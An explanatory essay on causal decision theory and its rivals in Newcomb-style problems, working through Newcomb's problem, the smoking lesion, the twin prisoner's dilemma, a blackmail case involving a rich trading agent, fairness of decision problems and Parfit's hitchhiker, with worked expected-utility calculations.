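# Principled and ad hoc revisions of causal decision theory in Newcomb-style problems

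## Causal decision theory and the cases that trouble it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Causal decision theory (CDT), one of its two standard theories, ranks acts by how good their effects would be, on average, given what the agent believes. Its rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks acts by how good the world probably is if the agent performs them.

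For most decisions the two rankings agree. They differ in Newcomb-style problems, where the act is correlated with something it does not cause, usually because someone has predicted the act. In several of these problems, agents who follow CDT reliably end up poorer, or in prison for longer, than agents who do not. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether this counts against the theory. Those who think so have proposed revisions, and philosophers also disagree about which revisions are better theories and which merely remove an embarrassing answer.

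### Acts, states and expected utility

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the rest of the world might be, so far as it matters to the result. The states must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the outcome will come about.

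The difficulty is in the phrase "the credence that it will come about". Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well have fun. She overlooks that studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose she has a 90% chance if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not, and her utilities are 1 for passing after studying, −8 for failing after studying, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. Then she should study, because studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

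So the weight on a state has to depend on the act. But there are two kinds of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will land heads, yet the first toss does nothing to the second. EDT counts dependence of this evidential sort. CDT counts only influence. Writing A for an act and S for a state, the two rules are:

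**EDT:** EU(A) = Σ Cr(S / A) × U(A & S)

**CDT:** EU(A) = Σ Cr(S // A) × U(A & S)

EU(A) is the expected utility of act A. Σ means the sum of the terms for every state. U(A & S) is the utility of A's outcome in state S. The two formulas differ only in the credence term.

Cr(S / A) is ordinary conditional probability, the credence in S and A together divided by the credence in A. It is how confident the agent would be in S on learning that she does A. Cr(S // A), with two strokes, is her credence that S would obtain if she were to do A. Schwarz explains the difference with Germany's attempts to build a nuclear weapon during the Second World War. If Germany had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapon. Cr(S // A) corresponds to this way of supposing that Germany succeeded. Cr(S / A) corresponds to learning that Germany did succeed, in which case we would reasonably infer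 that something stopped Hitler from using the weapon, perhaps sabotage, because we know that Germany never dropped a nuclear bomb.

If the agent is sure that nothing she does can affect S, then Cr(S // A) equals Cr(S) for every act A, but Cr(S / A) may still vary from act to act. All the cases below except the last depend on this difference.

Philosophers have made the two-stroke credence precise in several ways. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter using the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would obtain". Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later wrote versions that do without conditionals and put the causal information into the states. Some recent authors use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They set the act by hand, cut the arrows that lead into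 it, and recalculate only what lies downstream. The versions can disagree in unusual cases, but they give the same answer on Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed which she will do, put the million in the opaque box if and only if the guess was one-boxing, and gone away. The agent knows all of this, and she wants only money.

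| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) analyze Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Let utility equal dollars. An agent who follows EDT conditions on her act, so she considers the million 99% likely to be there if she one-boxes and 1% likely if she two-boxes.

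- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box.

An agent who follows CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as a state that her acts cannot affect. She therefore uses the same credence p that the box is full when she evaluates each act.

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

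Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 better for every value of p from 0 to 1, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison, and she takes both boxes. But a good predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, in which case she leaves with $1,000.

The arithmetic restates an older and simpler argument. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. In the table, two-boxing gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not, so two-boxing dominates. The student also reasoned in this form, and went wrong. A defender of two-boxing can explain why the argument is good here but bad in the student's case by pointing out that studying affects whether the student passes, while taking the transparent box does not affect what is in the other box.

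The argument for taking both boxes can be made without mentioning dominance. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whether the opaque box was empty or full. The agent knows this advice before she hears it and, as Schwarz remarks in the textbook, can follow it even if the friend does not exist.

Suppose the predictor's accuracy is q, the same for both acts. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q, so one-boxing is better whenever q is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived this threshold and concluded that even a predictor barely better than a coin is enough to make EDT and CDT recommend different acts.

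People have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. Nozick found that almost everybody thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. A theory's verdict in a problem is the act it ranks first, so CDT's verdict, taking both boxes, had a modest lead.

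### Why many philosophers preferred CDT

Much of CDT's support comes from the smoking lesion case. If Newcomb's problem were the only case, it would be natural to favor the theory whose followers get the million.

Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion or gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often. An agent believes this, enjoys smoking a little and would hate to have cancer. In the textbook's numbers, smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. Her credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Under EDT, the value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and the value of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. An agent who follows EDT therefore gives up cigarettes to avoid evidence of a condition that she either already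 has or does not have. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whatever the chance of cancer, for the same reason that two-boxing is better by $1,000.

Abstaining looks silly to most people here. Lewis argued in *Causal Decision Theory* that the non-causal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Such a policy can also be expensive. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor has already filled the boxes and will reveal the contents of the opaque one unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent who follows EDT pays. She knows that once she sees inside she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and agents who take both boxes mostly find the opaque box empty. She therefore values looking at about $11,000 and not looking at about $990,000.

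Defenders of EDT have a reply about smoking, called the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire. Once she has noticed it, whether she smokes gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so Cr(cancer / smoke) equals Cr(cancer / abstain) and EDT favours smoking as well. The reply is good for an agent who knows her own desires and acts on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers, including Lewis, who doubt that it covers agents who lack such knowledge, and a theory of rational choice ought to yield sensible recommendations for them too.

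### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The police have arrested an agent and her exact psychological duplicate and put them in separate cells. Each may confess or stay silent. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, uses these sentences, with the agent's own given first:

| | Twin confesses | Twin stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent confesses | 5 years, 5 years | 0 years, 10 years |
| Agent stays silent | 10 years, 0 years | 1 year, 1 year |

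Neither cares how long the other serves. They cannot communicate, and each knows that the other thinks exactly as she does.

Let q be the agent's credence that her twin stays silent. Nothing she does in her own cell changes what happens in the other, so an agent who follows CDT uses the same q for both acts. Her expected sentence is 5 − 5q years if she confesses and 10 − 9q years if she stays silent. Confessing therefore shortens it by 5 − 4q years, which is five years if the twin is sure to confess and one year if the twin is sure to stay silent, so confessing dominates. She confesses, her twin does too, and they each serve five years, when they would each have served one if both had stayed silent.

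An agent who follows EDT treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's. If they are certain to choose alike, she compares one year with five and stays silent. If they choose alike only with probability m, her expected sentence is 10 − 9m years if she stays silent and 5m years if she confesses, so silence is better when m is above about 0.71. This threshold is well above Lewis's 0.5005 because the sentences here are all of the same order, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent gives up a thousand for a chance at a million.

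Lewis thought that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem were the same problem. Suppose that each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and that each gets a million if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand alone. This prisoner's dilemma is also a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction, since one good way to predict what somebody will do is to put a copy of her in the same position and watch. The prediction can come before, during or after the act, so long as the act has no influence on it. Some philosophers have since objected that the two problems do not match in every version. But if Lewis is even roughly right, nobody can dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction, because prisoner's dilemmas between people who reason somewhat alike are common. Lewis did not think this supported one-boxing. He held that the rational prisoner takes the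 thousand however alike the two prisoners are, because her choice does not affect her partner's.

### Blackmail

In both of these problems, the agent chooses without knowing the relevant state, which is the contents of the box or the choice of the twin. The blackmail case removes that uncertainty. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can reliably predict how it will respond to a threat. She has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, causing her and the agent to lose at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the only way to stop it is for the agent to send her $100 million. She will release the virus and make the demand only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

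Suppose that the demand arrives, and the agent follows CDT.

1. The virus is out. The agent's credence in that is 1, and nothing it does now can make it false.
2. If it pays, it loses $100 million.
3. If it refuses, the virus goes off and it loses $150 million or more.
4. Paying is better by at least $50 million, so it pays.

It is hard to find a bad step in that reasoning. But the researcher made her decision a day earlier. She read the agent's code, worked out that it would follow steps 1 to 4 and pay once threatened, and released the virus for that reason. If she had found that the agent would refuse, she would have expected to receive no payment and lose $150 million. She would then have left the agent alone, and it would have lost nothing.

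Soares and Fallenstein make the researcher a perfect predictor for simplicity, but the pattern also holds for a fallible one. Suppose she predicts either kind of agent correctly 99% of the time and threatens exactly those she expects to pay. An agent that would pay receives a threat 99% of the time and loses $99 million on average. An agent that would refuse receives a threat only 1% of the time, by mistake, and loses $1.5 million on average (taking the loss from the virus as exactly $150 million). Refusers do better on average as long as her accuracy is above 60%.

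The refusers' advantage comes entirely from the occasions on which nobody threatens them. On the rare occasion when somebody does, a refuser ends up $50 million worse off than a payer would. Schwarz and his critic in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* disagree about whether a threatened agent should care about the occasions without threats. Schwarz thinks it obvious that the agent should pay. If refusing now would deter future blackmailers, CDT would count that as an effect of the act, so the case is hard only when the agent is certain that no such threat will ever come again.

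Switching to EDT does not help either. Once the virus is out, learning that one will refuse is worse news than learning that one will pay, so an EDT agent also pays. CDT can be blamed for ignoring a correlation in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the blackmail case, the correlation is between the agent's response and a threat that has already arrived, and any agent who takes the threat as given and picks the best remaining act will pay.

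### A defect in the theory, or a bad result in one case

Even if paying the researcher is a mistake, one such case may not show a general defect in CDT. The theory might be wrong to count only effects, but followers of EDT, which does not count only effects, also pay. The fault may therefore lie in deciding after the threat instead of before it. Or there may be no fault, and the researcher has arranged matters so that a sensible agent does badly.

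The simplest change is to keep CDT and add a clause that forbids paying a blackmailer who has predicted the agent's response. This gives the wanted verdict, but the agent still confesses alongside its twin and takes both of Newcomb's boxes, and the only reason for the clause is that it removes a verdict somebody disliked. In this report, a revision is any change made in response to a disputed verdict, with no judgement implied. Revisions like the added clause are ad hoc. A principled revision follows from a general rule that has independent support, and it applies unchanged to other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have one in functional decision theory (FDT), on which the agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave one output rather than another. The fact that a change was made to handle the blackmail case doesn't show whether it is principled or ad hoc, since cases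 like these led most reformers to look for a new rule.

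## Deciding whether a verdict is a failure

CDT needs a revision only if at least one of its verdicts is wrong. The usual evidence is that agents who follow CDT end up worse off than agents who do not. Causal decision theorists mostly accept this but deny that it shows which choice was rational.

### The argument from riches

Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* records the taunt that gave the argument its name. One-boxers would ask two-boxers like him, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They thought two-boxers had chosen badly because they got only a thousand dollars while one-boxers got millions.

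Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million to take, because the predictor had set it aside for people who would choose irrationally. Gibbard and Harper had already made this point, and the causal decision theorist James Joyce later endorsed it. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money comes first and the irrational act does not cause it.

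He would have liked one-boxers to accept at least that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever irrationality turns out to be, but he found that they don't have to. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million for whichever choice EDT condemns.

- If EDT condemns one-boxing, the million goes to one-boxers. One-boxing is then excellent news, so EDT recommends it.
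- If EDT condemns two-boxing, the million goes to two-boxers, and EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT is indifferent, the predictor leaves nothing in either case. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so EDT is not indifferent.

An agent who follows EDT cannot expect the irrational choice to be the lucrative one, because by her standard the choice she expects to be lucrative is the rational one. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT does expect the choice she considers irrational to be the lucrative one. Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff, in which each could consistently keep its existing view about the riches.

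The two sides can agree on all the sums. *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Erica agrees that she would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both, but she still thinks she chose correctly. *Newcomb University*, a satirical dialogue, shows how strange the causal theorist's position can look from outside. In it, experts in avoiding electric shocks put their fingers in the outlets and get shocked, while children, animals and freshmen stay safe.

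### Unequal opportunities

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, argues that one-boxing has a foreseeably better return, according to Schwarz's summary in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that shares its title with Lewis's paper. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing returns an average of $900,000 and two-boxing an average of $101,000.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that "expected return" in this sense is what EDT tells agents to maximize, so someone who doubts EDT need not accept that rational agents maximize it. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. EDT's followers are richer on average, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives them better advice.

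To show the flaw in that inference, Wells describes a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as Newcomb's, but yesterday an observer looked at the agent's eyes and put the million in the opaque box if she judged them to be blue. Every month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue makes a million almost every month because of his eye color, and Green makes a thousand. Yet Blue gives up $1,000 each time, and Green could not have done better. EDT also recommends taking both boxes, since an agent who knows his own eye color learns nothing about it from his choice.

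Suppose that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, and expects one-boxing if and only if the scan shows a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells concludes that one-boxers are rich for the same kind of reason as Blue. Unlike two-boxers, they usually have a chance at a million.

The comparison is good for a choice made after the scan, when the agent can no more change the contents of the box than Green can change his eyes. It is weaker for ways of choosing. Green would still have green eyes if he became a one-boxer, and he would now go home with nothing, whereas a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who became a one-boxer before a reliable scan would start finding millions. Opportunities are unequal in both problems, but only in Newcomb's problem does the inequality depend on how the agents choose. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they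 say that an agent only has to predictably take one box to get the high payout.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* gives another argument against excusing two-boxers on the ground that they lacked an opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of his own accord while a bystander stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Many philosophers say the bystander deprives him of any opportunity to act otherwise, even though the bystander never steps in. The paper argues that anyone who says this cannot also use the lack of opportunity to excuse two-boxers.

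Wells does not think that wealth is always irrelevant to rationality. If a fair coin decides what is in everybody's box, and one agent takes the box for free while another insists on paying $3,000 for it, the second agent's poverty is his own fault. Wells therefore looks for a problem where chance fills the box but EDT and CDT still disagree, and proposes this one:

1. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent will either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000.
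2. A predictor guesses which she will do, then sets a light. The light goes on if the box holds the check and he expects her to take it for free. It stays off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to buy. Otherwise he tosses a coin to set it.
3. The agent may look at the light at no cost before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

If the predictor is perfect, an agent who follows EDT and sees the light will buy the box whether the light is on or off. Buying is a sign that the predictor expected her to buy, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the check. When the light is on, buying is therefore worth $3,000, while taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667. When the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while buying leaves a one-third chance of the check and is worth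 about −$3,667. Before she looks, though, she expects to lose $2,000 on average by buying and to gain $1,000 on average by taking the box for free. So she pays the $2,000 to keep herself from looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. An agent who follows CDT looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

Wells thinks this refutes EDT. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that he has not described any decision problem in which his claim is true. It derives four possible problems from his example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all four. Even if Wells is right about EDT, his argument does not show that two-boxing is right, because someone can reject EDT and still think that CDT goes wrong in Newcomb's problem.

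### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are imagining different experiments. An experiment varies one thing, controls for the rest, and looks for a difference in the results. In decision theory, we can vary either the act or the theory the agent uses to choose acts.

He illustrates this with Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. A rich psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The psychologist says that last Friday he predicted your answer and paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it does not affect, including Friday's deposit, people who accept the bill always have $1,000 more than if they had refused. If we instead vary the decision theory, the psychologist's prediction varies with it, so people whose theory tells them to refuse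 tend to have a million, while those whose theory tells them to accept tend to have a thousand.

Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene does not need EDT to defend one-boxing. He calls a theory "success-first" if its justification is that agents who use it do well in experiments of the second kind. To run one, we specify the agent's beliefs, imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out how agents with different theories fare on average. In the smoking lesion case, smoking does better, as most people think it should, because neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion. Abstaining only loses the agent the pleasure of smoking.

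EDT is not a success-first theory, though its followers do well in the ordinary Newcomb problem. If both boxes are transparent, an agent who follows EDT already knows whether the million is there, so she takes both boxes, and an accurate predictor will have left her only the thousand. An agent who follows a success-first theory takes only one box in this version too.

Greene cares about the second experiment because he thinks it would be odd if rationality were a handicap. Among agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he thinks the rational ones should tend to do best. He also rejects the claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, and one who looked for irrationality as such would be setting a different problem. Greene says that if causal decision theorists think rationality means picking the act with the best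 effects, they should simply admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

Many of them do admit it, which is why his argument will not persuade them. The person on the way to the bank is choosing whether to take a thousand dollars, not which decision theory to follow. Even if she were choosing a theory, it would be too late to affect Friday's deposit. Greene explains clearly why the two sides give different answers, but you would prefer his second experiment only if you already agreed that rationality should not be a handicap.

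### Two scores for the blackmail case

The blackmail case also has two possible scores, depending on which experiment we choose. If we count from the moment a threat arrives, a payer loses $100 million and a refuser loses $150 million, so paying is better every time.

Or we can count every encounter with a potential blackmailer, including those that lead to no threat. Let q be the share of blackmailers who threaten everyone, whatever they predict. The others threaten only agents they expect to pay. If they predict perfectly, a known payer is threatened and loses 100 at every encounter. A known refuser is threatened only by the share q, and so loses 150q on average. Refusers lose less on average when 150q is less than 100, or q is below two thirds.

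Suppose that 30% of blackmailers make their threat regardless of what they predict. A refuser then loses an average of 45 per encounter, while a payer loses 100. The refuser still loses 150 per threat, because this score divides the same total loss by the number of threats instead of the number of encounters.

Real predictors make mistakes. Let e be the chance that a selective blackmailer misjudges an agent, in either direction. A payer now receives a threat with probability q + (1 − q)(1 − e), and a refuser with probability q + (1 − q)e. Refusing is cheaper when

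150 × [q + (1 − q)e] < 100 × [q + (1 − q)(1 − e)],

which, for error rates up to 40%, simplifies to q < (2 − 5e)/(3 − 5e).

| Chance of misjudging the agent | Refusing is cheaper if the share who attack regardless is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 66.1% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 0% |

A small error in prediction hardly matters with these stakes, but it matters a great deal when the demand is small compared with the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and an agent who follows FDT refuses. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the same agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) FDT recommends the policy that scores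 best over all encounters, so it sometimes recommends paying.

Schwarz grants that the wider score makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime. He also allows that, given what our world is like, FDT might be the more profitable theory for people who care only about themselves. But he does not think this is how to find the right decision theory. In the comments under his post, he proposes judging a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He says selfish agents do better with CDT by that test, but adds that he cannot prove his test is the more adequate one.

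The disagreement is sharpest for a refuser who has just received a threat. If prediction is perfect, she can work out that this blackmailer belongs to the share q and would have attacked anyway, so her refusal has not protected her from him. By Schwarz's test, she should pay. Someone who scores whole lifetimes still thinks she should refuse, since her disposition to refuse even after a threat is why the other blackmailers have left her alone.

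### Which problems are fair

Anyone can invent a problem in which a bad theory wins. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would prosper if a reliable predictor rewarded everyone who used it and punished everyone else. Perhaps one-boxers look good in Newcomb's problem for a similar reason.

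Yudkowsky and Soares point out that alphabetical decision theory gives bad answers almost everywhere else, so we can dismiss its one success. The smoking lesion case provides similar evidence against EDT. A critic who wants to dismiss FDT's success in the same way needs independent evidence against FDT, because whether one-boxing is rational is itself in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the alphabet predictor rewards a way of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor rewards agents for taking one box regardless of how or why they do it.

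Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They claim that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in fair problems, and say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair one where it loses to a rival. Critics have proposed two candidates, Procreation and Bomb.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, offers a different kind of counterexample, Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. A demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb problem, and has put a million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted two-boxing. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since nothing counts against doing so. Agents who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and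 agents who would two-box there get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, since each demon gives a million to people with a disposition it favors.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already set such cases aside. They mention a mind reader who pays a million to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and say that no theory is safe if agents in one problem can be punished for what they would do in another. Their definition excludes Newcomb's Revenge for this reason. But a defender of CDT can ignore the definition if the only motive for it is to protect FDT's record.

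Which problems count as fair depends on what "depends" means. Schwarz argues that a causal decision theorist will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz can only vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, and he thinks that reading is made to fit FDT.

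Fairness can be defined without mentioning any decision theory. On this definition, a problem is fair if any two agents who would act alike in it can expect the same result. Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor treats all one-boxers the same way, whatever their reasons. The blackmail case is also fair, provided that acting alike includes what the agents would do if somebody threatened them. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair, because two agents can both take both boxes and one of them will leave with a million more. So we can exclude Newcomb's Revenge without assuming FDT.

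This reading also lets in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares want to exclude. In a footnote, they imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Any two agents who act alike are treated alike, so the problem is fair in the sense just given. But Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that we should compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from his own copy. They admit that they do not know how to make such substitutions in a principled and general way. Until somebody does, they are relying on intuition to decide which of FDT's defeats count against it.

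Greene uses a looser filter, asking only that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. This rules out the alphabet predictor and keeps Newcomb's problem, but it seems to keep Newcomb's Revenge as well, since the demon there looks for an act rather than a theory. Someone who measures theories by success would then have to say that Newcomb's Revenge matters less because it is rare. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while hardly anybody meets a demon who punishes trustworthiness. Schwarz replied that real people also care about the other person, their own integrity and their reputation, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems. Either way, if frequency decides how much a problem matters, one-boxing is the better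 disposition only in worlds with the right mix of predictors.

### Whether any measure is neutral

In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld doubts that measuring performance can settle the dispute. He says there is no agreed measure of which of two decision theories does better, even in a single problem. He suspects that finding such a measure would be about as hard as finding the right decision theory, because each plausible measure goes naturally with a plausible theory.

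In every decision problem, the agent's utilities measure how good each outcome is, but they do not determine which outcomes to compare. CDT looks better if we compare the one-boxer's million with what she would have had by taking both boxes as they stood. EDT looks better if we compare it with what two-boxers usually get. FDT looks better than either if we compare what agents with different decision procedures can expect before anyone has predicted anything, and include problems with blackmail and transparent boxes.

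Performance can still rule out some theories. An agent who buys a box he could have had for free does worse on all of these comparisons, and an agent who picks options in alphabetical order does worse on all of them in most problems. But the comparisons give conflicting results in Newcomb's problem and the blackmail case, which are the cases we most wanted to use them to settle.

Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, "properly spelled out", gives a problematic verdict. The qualification lets him blame some bad verdicts on how CDT was formulated, since it has many detailed versions and, he complains, its critics often consider only a sketchy one. In the blackmail case, though, he accepts the verdict as it stands, while conceding that he can't prove it correct from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept. But he denies that the standard theories rest only on intuitions about cases.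 Philosophers have also supported them with representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on rational preference, such as that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Schwarz would like to know which of CDT's conditions Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

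## Finding how far a failure extends

Suppose that one of CDT's disputed verdicts really is wrong, and that the agent should, say, take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Critics often conclude that CDT has a general defect. They may mean any of three things:

1. CDT does not give the right verdict in every case.
2. The feature of CDT that produced this verdict also produces wrong verdicts in other problems.
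3. CDT is unreliable in the problems that agents actually meet.

One wrong verdict proves only that CDT is not right in every case. A wrong time in a railway timetable may be a single misprint, or the printer may have forgotten that the clocks change in March, in which case every time after that date is wrong too. Similarly, we have to find out why CDT gives a wrong verdict before we know which of its other verdicts to doubt. To know whether people can rely on CDT, we also need to know which decisions they face.

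A single counterexample is enough for some purposes. Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of the best available decision in any setting, so they think edge cases are worth exploring even if people seldom meet them. A commenter on Schwarz's post about FDT compares thought experiments to the unit tests that programmers run on their code, where even a contrived test is useful because a correct program would pass it. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. But even a critic who is sure that CDT has failed a test needs to know why before trying to repair the theory.

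### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of a verdict, we can change only one feature of the theory or the problem and see whether the verdict changes. CDT makes two assumptions that might cause the verdict. The causal assumption is that when an agent compares her acts, she holds fixed everything that they do not cause. The updating assumption is that she first takes account of everything she has observed, and compares her acts only in the situations she still thinks possible.

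MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write CDT and EDT in a way that separates the two assumptions:

**CDT:** E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

**EDT:** E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar. D is the agent's decision, d is the act under consideration, and Obs = obs means that she has observed obs. The "do" stands for the arrow-cutting operation from the first section, after which the act is no evidence about its own causes. Both formulas include the observation, and they differ only in the "do".

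If CDT and EDT give different verdicts in a problem, the difference must come from the causal assumption. If they give the same wrong verdict, we should check whether updating is responsible by changing what the agent sees.

CDT and EDT disagree in Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing informative before choosing. Two-boxing therefore comes from the causal assumption.

### Transparent boxes and a lift to the city

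In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees the million, then under CDT taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the second is worth $1,000,000. The figures are the same under EDT, since the agent's choice gives no further evidence about a box the agent can see into.

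We changed only what the agent sees, and EDT's verdict changed from one box to two, so updating is responsible for the verdict here. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who would leave the $1,000 beside a full box can expect $990,010 before she looks, while someone who would take it can expect only $11,000. (Both figures assume that the agent takes the $1,000 if the second box is empty.) Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the box contains.

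We can use the same change to sort people's intuitions. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, the one-boxers agreed with EDT's verdict, but few of them reasoned as EDT recommends. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this supports taking one box even when both are transparent.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as transparent Newcomb but a different story. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

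Once she is in the city, paying will cost her $1,000 and can't affect whether the driver rescues her, so an agent who follows CDT refuses to pay. An agent who follows EDT also refuses, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only of a loss. If she foresees this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

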